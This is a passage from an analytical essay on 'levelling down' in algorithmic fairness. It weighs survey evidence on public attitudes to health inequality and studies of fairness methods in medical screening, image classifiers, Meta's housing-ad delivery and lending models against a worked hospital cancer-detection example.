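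Whether a frontier contains such a stretch depends on the system's inputs. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if each group's best system makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. Otherwise the inputs are group-skewed, as they might be if a hospital keeps better records about rich patients than about poor ones. In the example, Raise both is the best system for B, but it misses 35% of B's cancers and only 5% of A's, so the inputs are skewed. With balanced inputs, any move along the frontier that helps one group makes the other worse off, and a smaller gap can't justify making both groups worse off. Of the two healthcare datasets that Liang and colleagues examined, one was skewed. The other was a borderline case of balance, in which each group's best system made equal errors for both groups.

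People with different values will choose different points on the frontier. Someone who wants the fewest errors overall would choose Raise both, and so would someone who applies maximin. Someone who ranks by the gap first would choose Cut A. A designer who wants the fewest errors with a gap of no more than 20 points would choose the two-thirds mixture. The pluralist egalitarian would choose Raise both if the weight on the gap is below 4/3 and Cut A if it is above. Liang and colleagues show that varying the weights on each group's errors and on the gap traces out the whole frontier.

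They take no position on which of these preferences is right, but they define fairness as a smaller gap. On that definition, Raise A only is less fair than Start, and a designer can accept it only for the sake of accuracy. Someone who denies that a wider gap is unfair in itself has no reason to move from Raise both towards Cut A, and in this example would be left with only Raise both.

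## What people judge fair in experiments

Both sides in this dispute appeal to what people find believable about particular cases. Economists have collected such reactions from thousands of respondents, mostly to find out how much total health the public would give up for a more equal distribution. Some of their questions have the same structure as the choice between Start and Raise A only, with respondents deciding whether a group that is already ahead should gain more while the other group gains nothing.

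### Extra years for the higher class

In 1999, interviewers asked a representative sample of Spaniards to choose between two health programmes that cost the same. They told people that life expectancy was 75 for the higher social class and 70 for the lower. One programme would add two years for both classes, and the other would add four years for the lower class only. People who preferred the second programme then saw weaker versions of it, until it added only two years for the lower class. Of the 973 people who gave valid answers, 57% still preferred it to the first programme, which would give the lower class the same two years and the higher class two years as well.

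*Is more health always better?* (Abásolo and Tsuchiya, 2009) reports a second survey, designed to answer critics of that one. The first survey hadn't let people call the programmes equally good, so those who cared only about the lower class had to pick one anyway. The critics also suspected that people who repeatedly chose a programme as it got slightly worse might stick with it for too long. For the second survey, interviewers visited 1,211 people at home in December 2004 and got complete, valid answers from 1,013.

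A group of 341 people answered the question closest to Raise A only, which was about two programmes. The lower class would gain two years under both. The higher class would gain two years under one and more under the other.

| Higher class's gain under the unequal programme | Chose equal gains | Chose the unequal programme | Called them equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 49.4% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
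| 3 years | 61.3% | 38.7% | not offered |
| 3.5 years | 62.1% | 37.9% | not offered |
| 4 years | 62.4% | 37.6% | not offered |
| 4.5 years | 62.7% | 37.3% | not offered |

Abásolo and Tsuchiya infer that concern for equality takes over once people regard the gap as too large. A simpler reading of the counts is that most respondents objected either to any extra gain for the higher class or to none. In the first row, 45 people called the programmes equally good. In the second, where they couldn't give that answer, 41 more people chose equal gains and 4 more chose the unequal programme. After that, the higher class's gain grew by another year and a half, but only five more people chose equal gains.

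Economists say that the people who chose equal gains violate monotonicity, which here means that improving one group's health always makes society better off if the other group's health stays the same. The 13% who saw no difference also violate it, but they could accept the Pareto condition, which allows ties.

Another 327 people answered a revised version of the 1999 question, and 200 of them (61%) preferred two years for the lower class alone to two years for both. When the programme for the lower class alone offered only a year and a half, 165 people, or half the group, still preferred it. They chose less health for both classes than the other programme offered, which goes further than Cut A, because Cut A leaves group B where it was. Randomising the order of the choices made no significant difference, nor did swapping the programmes' positions on the page.

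### How much depends on the questionnaire

Several researchers have doubted that so many people want others to live shorter lives. Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023), in *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, suspected that an abstract question about unnamed programmes confuses people. In March 2022 they surveyed 495 people online in the US and the UK. Some chose between unnamed health programmes, and others chose between ways of distributing scarce COVID-19 medication after reading how Utah had rationed it. Both versions used the same numbers. One option gave 1.7 extra years to the richest fifth of the population and 1.3 to the poorest fifth. The last alternative gave both groups less but narrowed the gap. In the abstract version 36.2% levelled down by choosing this last alternative, compared with 26.4% in the COVID-19 version.

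An earlier study by Ali and colleagues found a similar drop when the programme was bowel cancer screening, a choice very like the hospital's.

Comerford and colleagues found that 30% of respondents contradicted themselves. Of these, 63.9% levelled down, compared with 17.5% of everyone else. They take this as strong evidence of confusion, but part of the difference follows from how they define a contradiction. If somebody prefers the 1.7 and 1.3 option to one that gives 1.3 years to each group, but then rejects it for the last alternative, which gives the poorest less than either, that final choice is the contradiction. Anyone who levels down by mistake at the end is therefore counted as contradicting themselves. The 17.5% is probably a better guide to how many people meant to level down.

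Among the 321 respondents whose answers fitted a recognisable view, more than 60% in every version of the survey either preferred that the rich not gain more or thought it made no difference.

Explaining the question can greatly change the answers. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, invited 60 members of the public in York to half-day sessions and analysed the answers of 59. The richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. One programme would add seven years for the rich and three for the poor. The other would add three for the rich and an amount for the poor that fell from eight years to two over seven questions. In the sixth question, the poor gained three years under either programme, while the rich gained seven under the first and three under the second.

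Of those who answered on paper, 75.9% gave the rich group's extra years zero or negative value. After they watched an animated debate between characters with different views about justice, the figure fell to 20.7%. Most of those who changed their minds moved to a version of the priority view. Among people who used an interactive version that showed what each answer meant for total health and for inequality, the figure was 23.3% from the start.

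The egalitarian answers were not necessarily mistakes, because the way the alternatives were presented may have swayed people. In the video, the character who defended strict equality was labelled a "Socialist", while the one who defended a compromise was called pragmatic and spoke last and longest. In the interactive version, a new group, over a quarter of users, favoured the rich, but the slider started at the end of the scale that favours the rich. Cookson and colleagues don't claim that the later answers are closer to the truth, only that the earlier ones are less stable than they look.

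*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) reports a national survey from March 2023 that used the same seven questions. After a short video, 40.9% of the 440 people with consistent answers preferred that the rich gain three years rather than seven, even though the poor would gain three either way. In similar surveys, the figures were 27.0% in the UK and 39.5% in Japan. The US also had the largest share of people favouring the rich, at 32.7%, which Shimamoto and colleagues think political polarisation may explain.

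Laziness could also explain some of the answers. Of the 440 respondents, 154 chose the second programme all seven times, which counts as strict egalitarianism, and 132 chose the first all seven times, which counts as favouring the rich. Together they make up 65% of the sample, and someone clicking the same button to get through the survey would produce one of these patterns. People who took longer over the survey were also somewhat less averse to inequality. More than half of the original 965 respondents gave answers too inconsistent to use.

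Researchers can screen out careless answers, but it is hard to do this neutrally. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, surveyed 1,101 Dutch adults and kept only the 472 who passed five checks of understanding, speed and consistency. The answers that passed were less extreme. The median respondent in the screened group valued a gain to the worse-off fifth 2.6 times as highly as a gain to the better-off fifth, and so still saw a gain to the better-off as good. But one of the checks was a question about monotonicity, so the screening may also have removed people who sincerely think a gain for the better-off can make things worse.

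### Incomes, and real money

The economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv similar questions about income. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) summarise the results in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*. The students compared lists of five incomes in an imaginary country whose people differed only in income, and said which list would make the country better off. Monotonicity is the principle that a country is better off if one person's income rises and nobody else's falls. Only 54% of the students agreed with it when they compared numbers, and 55% when they read it in words. Students rejected it mainly when the person who gained was already near the top.

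In laboratory experiments, where the choices determine what real people are paid, the results are very different. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment by Beckman and colleagues in the US, Russia, Taiwan and China, in which groups of five voted between two lists of payments that were identical except that one gave extra to one or more people. When voters didn't know which payment would be theirs, they rejected the extra money in only about 10% of comparisons. When they did know, the rate ranged from 6.8% in the US to 28% in China.

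Self-interest explains some, but not most, of people's support for the gain behind this "veil of ignorance", where it could turn out to be theirs. Traub and colleagues tested something close to this with 252 students in Hannover. Students who might receive any of the payments respected the principle in 92% of comparisons. Students who decided for others, with nothing of their own at stake, still respected it in 82%. It may matter more that the people who would lose the money were in the same room, since it is harder to deny a few euros to a fellow student than to deny four years of life to "the richest fifth" on a form.

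Question format also matters when nothing is at stake. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how valuable it is to raise somebody's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The value of a rise from 2 to 3 was set at 100. The median respondent valued a rise from 9 to 10 at 49, roughly as a prioritarian would. Respondents valued a gain at zero in only 353 of about 14,500 answers. However, the dial didn't go below zero, so nobody could say that a gain was bad. The question also didn't mention anybody whom the gain would leave further behind, so it gave egalitarians no gap to object to.

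### What the answers might mean

Someone who turns down a gain for the better-off may dislike the gap itself, but there are other explanations. Maximin is the easiest to test, because its supporters should be indifferent when the worse-off group gets the same under both programmes. Only 13% of the Spanish respondents and 4.3% of the American ones were indifferent. Maximin also can't explain why half of the other Spanish group turned down an extra half-year of life for the lower class to stop the higher class gaining two years, since its supporters would have accepted the half-year.

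Misunderstanding explains some of the answers, as the COVID-19 version and the York sessions show, but it doesn't always push people towards equality. Layard and Oparina found almost no aversion to inequality among people who said the question made no sense to them, and much more among those who understood it. Confused people may choose whichever answer the format makes easiest.

Another possibility is that people distrust or dislike the privileged group, since in most of the health surveys the group with better health was also richer. Abásolo and Tsuchiya tested this by asking about 100 rich and 100 poor people with the same life expectancy. Around 80% preferred giving everyone an extra year to giving only the rich two years, but only 53% preferred it to giving only the poor two years. So a substantial minority favoured the poor even when their life expectancy was no lower. In the Dutch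 survey by Robson and colleagues, 31% gave up more total health when the worse-off group was labelled as the poorest fifth than when it had no label, while 52% made the same choices either way.

People also dislike health gaps between strangers they know nothing about. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, gave 337 people in the UK a budget to divide between three patients, some of whom would benefit more than others from the same resources. When participants saw only the patients' initials, none chose the division with the most total health. Showing the patients' incomes strengthened the preference for equality a little. Telling participants that low income caused the poor health didn't strengthen it further, on average, which is surprising if people object mainly to injustice between classes. But participants had to spend the whole budget, so the experiment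 measures how far people will sacrifice one patient's gain for another's, not whether they would refuse a gain that leaves nobody worse off.

People might also reject four extra years for the rich because they suspect the money could have helped the poor instead. The surveys encourage this suspicion. In the original Spanish questionnaire, the first choice showed that the same money could buy four years for the lower class, and later versions offered less and less for the same money. The question in the table above avoids that sequence, but it still describes a government programme that somebody designed to help the higher class more. Cookson and colleagues didn't ask people to explain their answers, so we can't tell how many had this in mind. Those who did were answering a different question from the one about Raise A only, where group B could not have had the improvement.

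Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that respondents may believe poor people's lives get worse when others pull further ahead, even if their own incomes stay the same. This reading would suit defenders of the Pareto condition, because respondents would then not be endorsing a change that is worse for some and better for nobody. Amiel and Cowell (1993), in *Monotonicity and the Pareto Principle*, show that monotonicity and the Pareto principle differ if individuals care how income is distributed.

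Other evidence suggests that people pay attention to who falls behind whom. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) asked 1,028 people in France whether moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality. Respondents agreed in only 38% of cases, or 52% among those who passed a test of understanding. Such a transfer can leave the poorest person further behind. If four people have 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third gives one unit to the second, the gap between those two shrinks, but the gap between the poorest person and the next poorest grows. Respondents gave more support to transfers that also helped everyone poorer than the recipient.

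This reading is less natural for health than for income, since it isn't obvious that a poor person's life goes worse because rich people live to 82 instead of 80. Some respondents also reject the gain even when the question is about well-being itself. Schokkaert and Tarroux mention a 1978 study in which McClelland and Rohrbaugh framed the question in terms of utility and still found limited support for the Pareto principle.

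People's answers may also depend on whether they see themselves as withholding a benefit or taking one away. The health surveys show respondents how long each group lives now and offer only gains, so levelling down means giving some people a smaller gain. Cookson and colleagues suggest that fewer people would level down if it looked like harming somebody. In the hospital example, the surveys are therefore better evidence about refusing "Raise A only" than about adopting "Cut A".

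### Choosing a programme and calling it fair

Most of these studies ask which programme people would choose, or which would make a community better off, rather than which is fairer. A respondent could think that seven years for the rich and three for the poor is less fair than three for each, and still choose it because four extra years of life matter more. Temkin and Broome allow for this kind of judgement in other cases. The 37.5% of Spanish respondents who accepted the extra half-year for the higher class may therefore include people who thought it unfair, and some who refused it may have had reasons unrelated to fairness.

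Researchers who study algorithms more often ask people about fairness directly. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) showed people how accurate separate models were for two racial groups, then had them rate the fairness of several options for a system's accuracy on each group. When the separate models were equally accurate, people rated equal accuracy as fairer than unequal accuracy. When the models differed by 10%, people gave the highest ratings to the option that kept the difference. So a gap didn't look unfair to people who had evidence that it reflected what was achievable for each group. This fits measures that compare each group with its own potential better than a plain gap measure. However, the study doesn't test Raise A only, because respondents rated finished systems and not a change that helped one group.

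*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that views of algorithmic fairness vary considerably between domains, and that for loans people prefer decisions that take account of how likely each applicant is to repay. A person might accept a gap in lending but reject the same gap in cancer screening.

Even if a well-designed survey about fairness found a large majority on one side, that wouldn't prove the majority right. Schokkaert and Tarroux say that popular support doesn't make a view ethically acceptable. But they also think philosophers should count other people's judgements among the facts a theory has to fit, since the intuitions of well-paid professors may be biased. Freiman and Lerner (2023) take up this idea in *Does equality matter for its own sake?* by examining the levelling-down objection experimentally.

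The surveys are most relevant to how many people share the intuition behind the levelling-down objection. A sizeable minority, and about half in Spain, chose as if they didn't, and some of them answered every question coherently. This makes it harder to dismiss the comparative view as one that only philosophers hold. But the numbers give that view only limited support, because one short video moved most of the York respondents who had given strictly egalitarian answers on paper to a more moderate view.

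## What happens when systems are made to close the gap

Respondents to these surveys chose between programmes that others had already designed. Developers of machine-learning systems often set a target instead, and a computer searches through many possible versions of the system for the one that scores best. If the target penalises a gap between groups, the search can close the gap in ways the developers never considered.

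### The cheapest way to equal rates

Many systems estimate each person's chance of having a condition such as cancer and flag everybody above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off for a group finds more of its cases but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that most researchers define fairness as reducing the gap between groups while keeping as much of the original system's accuracy as possible.

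Suppose that at Start the hospital flags everyone with at least a 50% chance of cancer, which gives the fewest errors if a missed cancer and a false alarm count the same. Each group has 100 patients with cancer. In group A, the 30 flagged patients with the lowest scores include 20 with cancer. In group B, the 100 unflagged patients with the highest scores include 20 with cancer. The hospital can close the gap by moving either group's cut-off.

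| Change | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors | Detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop flagging the 30 patients in A | 20 more | 10 fewer | 10 more | (60, 60) |
| Start flagging the 100 patients in B | 20 fewer | 80 more | 60 more | (80, 80) |

Both changes reduce the gap to zero, so a gap measure scores them the same. A search for the most accurate system with no gap will end at Cut A (60, 60), because it adds only 10 errors. This happens even if nobody wants group A's patients to lose anything.

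The result depends on how heavily the developers weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. If they count one missed cancer as three false alarms, the change in A adds 50 to the total error and the change in B adds only 20, so the same search ends at (80, 80). The result switches at 2.25 false alarms per missed cancer. In this example, finding more of group B's cancers causes many false alarms because the system can't easily tell those cancers from healthy cases. The hospital may have little data about B. So levelling down is most likely when the system is worst at recognising the cancers of the group that is behind.

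Equal error rates are harder to reach than equal detection rates, because false alarms must match too. Suppose the hospital is willing to wrongly flag 5% of healthy people, and at that level it can find at most 80% of the cancers in A and 60% of those in B. If both rates must be equal across groups and false alarms stay at 5%, neither group's detection rate can exceed 60%, so the system can't make full use of its better information about group A. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports a case like this. Adjusting the cut-offs met the fairness constraint but made every group's results worse by a similar amount, and an auditor could truthfully have reported that the system had become fairer.

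### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

Researchers first saw this clearly in computer vision. In *Leveling down in computer vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The methods narrowed gaps by making the classifiers worse for all groups, with the largest drop for the groups that had been doing best. Many of the methods lowered performance even for the most disadvantaged group, although people usually defend such methods as a trade-off in which overall performance falls a little so that the system can serve disadvantaged groups better.

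One explanation for why a fairness constraint can make a model worse for every group is the model's size. A simple model can't fit everybody's data well, so making it concentrate on group B can improve accuracy for B while reducing it for A. A large image model can fit almost every picture it trains on, from either group. It makes most of its mistakes on new pictures, and a constraint on the training data does little to prevent those. According to the summary in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), these models still have almost no training error under a fairness constraint but do badly on new data, which harms every group.

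Zietlow and colleagues recommend against using most methods designed for simple models on large ones. The only method they tested that improved results for the disadvantaged groups was their version of augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered or artificial examples. The classifiers therefore had room to improve for those groups, but the gap-closing methods failed to produce that improvement.

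These results are worse than Cut A, which leaves B unchanged. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group has as much reason to object as someone who cares about the total. Even an egalitarian would have to give equality a great deal of weight to recommend the change.

Few developers argue that equality is all that matters in fairness, but they commit themselves to that view when they adopt a measure that counts only the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this problem "strict egalitarianism by default". They also found that researchers who published fairer systems didn't do the measurement or analysis needed to justify levelling down. A reader who sees only a smaller gap and a slightly lower overall accuracy can't tell whether group B gained anything.

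The label fits some developers better than others. A developer who requires a gap of zero before considering accuracy gives equality priority over everything else. One who allows a larger gap in return for enough extra accuracy is closer to a pluralist egalitarian such as Temkin. But in the hospital example, even the pluralist may choose Cut A if each extra false alarm counts as much as a missed cancer.

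### Setting a minimum instead

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the requirement that groups have equal rates with a minimum rate constraint. The developer chooses the lowest acceptable level for some rate, requires every group to reach it, and can then see how much performance is lost by raising that minimum. The researchers demonstrate the method on Adult, a widely used set of US census records from which systems learn to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000.

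The hospital can follow the same steps.

1. It chooses a detection rate that every group must reach, say 70%.
2. It checks the groups at Start. A is at 80 and already passes, while B is at 60 and fails.
3. It searches for the most accurate system that passes. Lowering A's rate doesn't help B to reach 70, so the search has to raise B's.
4. It flags 50 more patients in B, 10 of whom have cancer. The rates become (80, 70), with 10 fewer missed cancers and 40 more false alarms.

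Group B now gains and group A loses nothing, under the same way of counting errors that produced Cut A. The system makes 30 more errors than at Start, compared with 10 more under Cut A, and the developers have to accept that increase openly.

A minimum also treats raising group A alone differently from a gap measure. "Start" and "Raise A only" both fail a 70% minimum because group B is at 60%, and group A's extra fifteen points don't affect the result. The minimum is therefore a version of the sufficiency view, and it shares that view's difficulty about where to set the threshold.

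The minimum doesn't protect A's results above that level, either. If the hospital can only scan a fixed number of people, the easiest way to find more of B's cancers may be to scan fewer of A's patients until A is also down to 70. That wouldn't be levelling down, since B gains. The hospital could prevent it by adding a rule that no group may do worse than it does now, but it may be impossible to meet both rules, for example when nobody knows how to find more of B's cancers without taking scans from A.

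### Fewer people see the advertisement

The most detailed evidence from a system in commercial use comes from advertising on Meta's platforms, such as Facebook. In 2022 Meta settled US Department of Justice allegations that it delivered housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. It agreed to compare the sex and race make-up of the people who see each housing advertisement with that of the people who could have seen it, and to keep the difference small for most advertisements. Its software reduces the difference by raising or lowering the bids it makes on advertisers' behalf to show an advertisement to each user.

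Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the software from outside by buying advertisements. They ran each advertisement twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20, once with the software on and once with it off. To switch it on, they labelled the advertisement as housing, though it was for something else, such as a hair product, golf or a university. They built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They ran three repetitions for each combination of six advertisements and two characteristics, which gave them 36 pairs.

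The software did what the settlement asked. Without it, the racial make-up of the audience differed from the expected one by more than 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the difference was below 10% in every comparison and below 5% in 15 of them. Part of this improvement may come from how it was measured. Outsiders can't see the figures Meta uses for the expected make-up, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the software on, and those audiences will naturally be close to their own average.

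Regardless of that estimate, the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average with the software on, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the hair product, which Meta's system would normally show mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw the advertisement less. In a fifth, one group saw it much less, without a matching increase for the other.

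The settlement allows this because its terms concern shares, not totals. They also count how often the advertisement appears rather than how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing a job advertisement to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times would count as perfectly equal.

They then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's software did, for the same money. So the loss of reach came from how Meta chose to meet the target. But the experiment only compares two ways of closing a gap, so it doesn't show that splitting the budget leaves every group as well off as having no fairness rule. The campaigns were also small, and two versions of an advertisement went to different people to stop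 them competing with each other, so some of the difference may be due to what other advertisers were doing.

Competition between advertisers may explain why reach falls. Suppose an employer spends $100 on a job advertisement. Showing it to a man costs 10 cents and showing it to a woman costs 20, because shops are also bidding for women's attention. The advertisement reaches 600 men and 200 women.

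| Way of equalising | Men | Women | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 200 | $100 |
| Stop showing it to 400 men | 200 | 200 | $60 |
| Keep the budget the same | 333 | 333 | $100 |
| Keep the number of people the same | 400 | 400 | $120 |

All three changes give men and women equal numbers. Cutting the men's number is levelling down, and it suits a platform that can sell the 400 freed spaces to somebody else. If the total has to stay at 800, women's access doubles, but somebody has to pay another $20. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) simulated fairness rules in online advertising and found levelling down when one advertiser's competition strongly affected what others could reach. It disappeared when the rule also required the advertisement's total number of appearances to stay the same. A settlement could easily include that requirement, though it leaves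 open whether the platform or the advertiser pays.

### Loans, reoffending and other records

Levelling down is less common in systems that learn from tables of records than in those that learn from pictures. Chen and colleagues tested eight methods for reducing gaps on 44 prediction tasks, using data about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. They ran each method 20 times per task. Thirty-two of the tasks compared two groups, one of which the original system favoured.

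In these tasks, a method significantly lowered the favoured group's selection rate 52.0% of the time and raised the other group's rate 64.1% of the time. It lowered the other group's rate only 3.1% of the time. Detection rates, here the share of qualified people who get the favourable decision, moved the same way.

| Method | Favoured group's average detection rate | Other group's average detection rate |
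|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| Reweighting the training data | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| Equalised odds processing | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| FairSMOTE | 66.9 | 68.7 |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern because one group gains while the other loses, though the gains and losses aren't equal. With equalised odds processing, which adjusts a finished system's decisions, the favoured group loses over four points and the other group gains under three. With FairSMOTE, which rebalances the training data and removes biased labels, the favoured group loses less than four points and the other group gains more than eight. This difference would matter a great deal to somebody who weighs gains and losses, but a gap measure alone doesn't show it.

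They suggest that the pattern differs from the one in computer vision because what these models learn carries over to new cases. The models still made errors on about 9% of their training data, and the methods changed the two groups' rates in the same directions on training data and new data. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation that a fairness constraint can redistribute errors only if the model is still making some.

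Chen and colleagues then tried to keep the gains and avoid the losses by applying MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods, only to the group that was behind. MirrorFair trains one model on the real data and another on data with the groups changed, then combines their predictions. The favoured group kept its original decisions. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this approach gave the favoured group a significantly higher detection rate in 16 of the 32 tasks and a lower rate in one. The other group's rate was the same in 31 tasks, and overall accuracy was about the same.

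Going from the full method to the partial one therefore has the same structure as Raise A only, and it also scored as less fair on the gap measures. The gap in selection rates was significantly worse in 16 tasks and better in one, and the gap in detection rates was worse in seven and better in two.

Chen and colleagues see this as a limitation of the measures, since the partial method makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Someone who thinks fairness is comparative would reply that the measures are working as they should, and that the partial method leaves in place a lead the favoured group may never have deserved. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, but it shows that the disagreement arises with standard data and widely used measures, and that it affects which system a developer would choose.

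The partial method avoids creating losers by giving more people the favourable decision. The share who got it rose by 3.3 percentage points from the original system, compared with 2.3 points under the full method. For a bank, that difference would mean about ten more loans for every 1,000 applicants. Some would go to people in the favoured group who won't repay, since this group's false positive rate was higher in 18 tasks, and the bank would bear the losses. If the bank has money for only a fixed number of loans, it can't use the partial method, and lending to more people in one group means refusing somebody in the other.

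### Whether the system may know the group

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, explain some of these differences with a mathematical result. They ignore the practical problems of training and ask what the best possible system would do under a fairness constraint. The answer depends on whether the system may use a person's group when making a decision.

If it may, the best system has a separate cut-off for each group. Take the hospital's case, with equal numbers of cancers in the two groups and missed cancers counting the same as false alarms. For a target on detection rates, their formula reduces to

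A's cut-off = 0.5 ÷ (1 − k)

B's cut-off = 0.5 ÷ (1 + k)

where k is zero if there is no fairness constraint and grows as the constraint has more work to do. A's cut-off goes up and B's goes down, so A can't gain and B can't lose. Yang and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the data look like, for targets on selection rates, detection rates or false alarms.

The theorem rules out a system that makes group B worse off, but it allows levelling down, where A loses and B gains nothing. In the hospital example, closing the gap requires a k just above 0.25. A's cut-off rises to just above 67%, so the system drops the 30 patients. B's cut-off falls to just under 40%, but this finds no more cancers because nobody in B has a chance of cancer between 20% and 50%. The result is Cut A.

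If the system may not use group membership, the guarantee for B disappears as well. Suppose A's patients mostly attend an eastern clinic and B's a western one, and the hospital can set a cut-off for each clinic but not for each group. Raising the eastern cut-off might miss 20 more of A's cancers and 5 more of B's, because some of B's patients go there. The detection rate would fall from 80 to 60 for A and from 60 to 55 for B, so the gap would shrink from 20 to 5 but both groups would be worse off. Lowering the western cut-off might instead find 20 more of B's cancers and 5 more of A's, raising the rates to 85 for A and 80 for B, with the same gap of 5. Yang and colleagues show that both kinds of outcome can occur, depending on the data.

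The law often requires the second kind of system. Yang and colleagues note that anti-discrimination rules prohibit lenders and employers from using characteristics such as race or gender in their predictions, while doctors may sometimes use them. So a lender trying to close a gap can end up harming the group that both the target and the law are meant to protect. There may still be good reasons to forbid a bank from using different cut-offs for Black and white applicants, such as the risk that it would use them to discriminate. But a regulator who asks for a smaller gap and also forbids group-specific cut-offs should check each group's rate before calling the result a success.

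In practice, the two kinds of system are not fully distinct, because other information can reveal a person's group. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) trained a system without access to the group, and it still ended up with what were in effect different cut-offs for different groups. The more exactly other features reveal the group, the closer such a system should come to the one Yang and colleagues describe, which uses the group openly.

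### The best trade-off can favour the wrong people

Wilms and Heitz study a wider range of fairness targets, including maximin, priority for the worse off and a minimum level for each group. They ask which decision rules are Pareto-optimal, but in a different sense from the Pareto condition. They call a rule Pareto-optimal if no other rule gives the decision maker, such as a bank, more of what it wants without worsening the fairness score. The groups' own outcomes count only through that score. So if the score measures the gap between groups, a rule can be Pareto-optimal in this sense even when another rule is better for both groups.

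They prove that every such rule has a cut-off for each group. Usually the rule accepts people above the cut-off, but with some targets it accepts people below it, and so turns away the people most likely to succeed.

Suppose a bank's fairness target compares the share of borrowers in each group who repay. Group A has 100 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 100 with a 70% chance. Group B has 100 applicants, all with a 70% chance. If the bank lends to everyone, 80% of A's borrowers repay and 70% of B's do. The bank can't raise B's figure, because B's applicants are all equally likely to repay. To bring A's figure down to 70% while still lending to both groups, it would have to refuse the 100 applicants in A with the strongest case for a loan, without helping anyone in B.

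Few people would call this fairer. But a comparative theorist needn't defend it, since a claim to a loan presumably grows with the chance of repaying, and the rule puts weaker claims ahead of stronger ones within group A. The example counts against judging fairness by a single group average alone.

Wilms and Heitz also show that the best available trade-offs depend on the population, the decision maker's goals and the fairness score, but not on the kind of algorithm. Developers who optimise successfully will arrive at roughly the same rules whether they adjust the data, the training or the finished decisions. A hospital that dislikes Cut A therefore can't expect to avoid it by buying better fairness software with the same target. It has to change the target or collect information that makes B's cancers easier to find. For the same reason, a court or regulator could use these best trade-offs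 to check whether a company could have treated the groups more equally without getting worse results for itself.

### When it pays to hold one group back

These results concern targets that developers apply to one system at one time. Looking at a system this way can miss some benefits of lowering A's rate. The clearest case is when a good is scarce, which Mittelstadt and colleagues also mention as a possible justification. If university places are limited, for example, admitting fewer applicants from A makes room for more from B.

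How much B gains depends on how much good the resource does there. In the hospital example, dropping the 30 patients in A frees 30 follow-up scans. If the hospital gives them to patients in B who each have a 20% chance of cancer, it finds six more cancers in B and misses 20 more in A. The rates become 60 for A and 66 for B. B is now ahead, and even someone who gives priority to the worse-off group might hesitate. B also gains only if the freed resource reaches it. When a job advertisement stops appearing to 400 men, the platform can sell the space to a shop, which does nothing for women who want jobs.

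Lowering A's rate can also help B if A's lead itself harms B's members, by taking jobs from them or marking them as inferior. Refusing the Raise A only option could then protect B even if no resources move between the groups. The gap is a rough measure of that harm, and a developer who can measure the harm directly should do so.

A gap target might also change what developers do next. If the hospital can't use a better test for A until it has one for B, the company that makes the test has a reason to study B's cancers. But the company could also decide that the better test for A is no longer worth making, and then both groups lose. The choice depends on how much it would cost to improve the test for B and how much the company could earn. The target has a good chance of working if B lags because nobody has collected the data, but if the difficulty is scientific, the target mostly delays the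 benefit to A.

Time matters most when a gap causes itself to widen. Baumann classifies the feedback loops in which algorithms interact with their surroundings and can amplify a bias. In the earlier example, a tenth of B's patients lost trust in the hospital under Raise A only, and B's rate fell to 54. Suppose that another tenth of those who remain leaves every year after that.

| Year | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Total, compared with Start |
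|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 54.0 | 9.0 more |
| 2 | 95 | 48.6 | 3.6 more |
| 3 | 95 | 43.7 | 1.3 fewer |
| 4 | 95 | 39.4 | 5.6 fewer |
| 5 | 95 | 35.4 | 9.6 fewer |

Over the first four years, the hospital finds more cancers than it would have at Start, but by the end of the fifth its total is about four lower. If patients would have stayed had the gap not widened, the hospital would have found more cancers over the five years with the egalitarian target, and group B would have been better off with it from the beginning. If only one patient in a hundred left each year, B would still be above 57 after five years, and the hospital would have found far more cancers with Raise A only.

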